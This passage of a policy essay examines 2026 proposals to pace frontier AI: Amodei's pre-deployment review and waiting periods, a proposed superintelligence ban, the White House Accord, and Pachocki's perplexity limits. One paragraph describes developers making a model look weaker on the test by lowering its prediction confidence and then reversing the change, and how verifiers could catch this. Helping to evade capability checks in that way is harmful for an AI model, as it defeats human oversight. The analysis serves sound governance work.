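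In his November essay Amodei proposes federal rules that would apply earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it judged it unsafe. Developers would also have to reach safety thresholds before advancing. This would move the power to refuse from the company to the government and bind every American rival too. The proposal covers internal use, where Anthropic seems to see most of the danger. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that some forms of misalignment are more likely to cause catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use.

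Under the proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own rule is only 14 days, a difference that Parekh's *AI* (2026) also points out.

A developer could keep using its previous model during the wait, so research would be delayed by less than the full wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 45 days and a 14-day wait by seven. The rule would matter far more if AI began to design its successors in weeks, because a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, however capable the models became.

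Critics attack Amodei's plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's report that it relies on a regulator that nobody regulates, and that the leading companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. Those are serious worries about a body that could block any model. But that power is already concentrated in the companies' executives, who now decide whether to release a model and answer to fewer people than the regulator would. On the other side, thezvi asks in a post who would audit the risk assessments, and doubts that anyone can write requirements that a determined company couldn't evade.

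Anthropic's lobbying has also been less consistent than the essay. A draft bill the company shared with Congress leaked earlier in the autumn. On Calvin's reading, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

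A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control". For American developers, a ban that worked would remove both the reward for being first and the fear that a domestic rival would get it. Enforcing the ban in time would be difficult, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. The ban would therefore need to rest on something officials can measure during training.

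President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI. The Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so the new Congress may well pass some restrictions. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### Agreements on pace

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It can't bind their employers, but it shows executives how many people might object to a reckless release. Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also asked for embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and for safety talks with China while the United States keeps its chip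 export controls.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint reports that it relies on self-regulation, with several layers of oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to internal controls and outside assessment. OpenAI cites the Accord as one reason for admitting its four assessors, so it has had some effect. But it is not legally binding, and a developer that expects superintelligence to bring permanent supremacy would lose little from the embarrassment of breaking it.

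Altman thinks the Accord could lead to more, because the signatories agreed to establish common standards. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI likewise favours pacing through collective action by the leading developers, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor the results. OpenAI promises concrete proposals on pacing soon.

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

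The most specific proposal so far came on 22 November from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to compare their models using a measure called perplexity, and to agree on limits that nobody will cross until safety research catches up.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model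 and 0.69 for the second, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

OpenAI's published scores, as given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
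| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge in the last of these ranges. He does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring can improve. He therefore wants developers to stop at a first limit until they reach a stated milestone, such as a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

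The proposal doesn't set the first limit or a date for it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal also leaves open exactly what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. Developers are most likely to disagree about these decisions. A company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to declare its new monitoring method good enough.

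Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pachocki wants the limits to include other measurements. Without them, developers could stay within the perplexity limit and still make their systems more dangerous by other means.

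Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. A limit would then have to be very precise, but different developers' scores are hard to compare. If another model split the example text into six tokens instead of three and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Calculating the score per byte instead of per token solves this problem, provided that everyone uses the same text.

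Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make this comparison because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Other companies have no such arrangement, and the data come from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A common limit would need test data that every developer could trust and none could train on.

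### Would developers keep to a limit?

A common limit would help most by reducing each developer's fear that a rival will release first. In the worked example with a 10% risk of ruin, a developer holds back only if it thinks the chance that a rival will release is below 25%. An agreement that lowered this estimate from 50% to 20% would change its decision, even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

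With the same payoffs and a 5% risk, which was the median researcher's answer in the 2023 survey, a developer gains by breaking the limit even if it is certain its rival will keep to it. The gain is 25 on a scale where a safe first release is worth 100, so the agreement needs a penalty of at least 25. Existing American fines are all far smaller, and losing access to chips or data centres might be the only commercial penalty large enough.

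Verification would also have to catch cheating by developers near the limit, who would want their models to look worse on the test, not better as companies normally do. A developer could make all its model's predictions less confident, which raises its perplexity, and reverse the change after the test. A verifier with enough access could detect this by adjusting the predictions to give the best possible score. The verifier can run agreed text through a model without learning how the company trained it, so the test reveals few secrets. But the test can't measure a model that the developer keeps hidden, so somebody would also need to monitor the large data centres where training happens.

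A limit could even make the race closer. The leader would stop at the limit while its rivals caught up, and they would all start level when the limit rose. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the most risk when they are level. Successive limits help only if each new one is in place before the previous one is lifted.

American competition law is another obstacle, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact not to build a better product looks very much like one. Good intentions are a poor defence, since the Supreme Court ruled in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

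Any developer can still hold back its own model without an agreement, and safety standards that leave companies free to compete are often lawful. Developers can also campaign together for a law that imposes the limit, which would then protect them when they obey it. A president's approval isn't enough by itself, because customers and competitors can sue too. The White House Accord would therefore be a risky basis for a real limit on capability unless Congress supported it with a statute.

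Microsoft has backed Pachocki's call for transparency, but publishing a score is much easier than agreeing to stop. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and its product lead Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A developer that expected Google to keep releasing models at that pace would give little weight to a limit that Google hadn't accepted.

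Foreign developers are even harder to include. All six companies that signed the Accord are American, and Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies kept to a limit, a Chinese developer would probably reach it within that time. In the example where a 20% risk halves every two years, waiting a full year would only reduce the risk to about 14%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the American companies would then face the same decision with a much closer rival.

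The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and each side might in time learn something from it about the other's safety problems. The channel doesn't limit what either country may build. The first Chinese developer to pass a common limit might also publish its model's weights, and companies everywhere could then build on a system that exceeds the limit, whatever they had agreed to.
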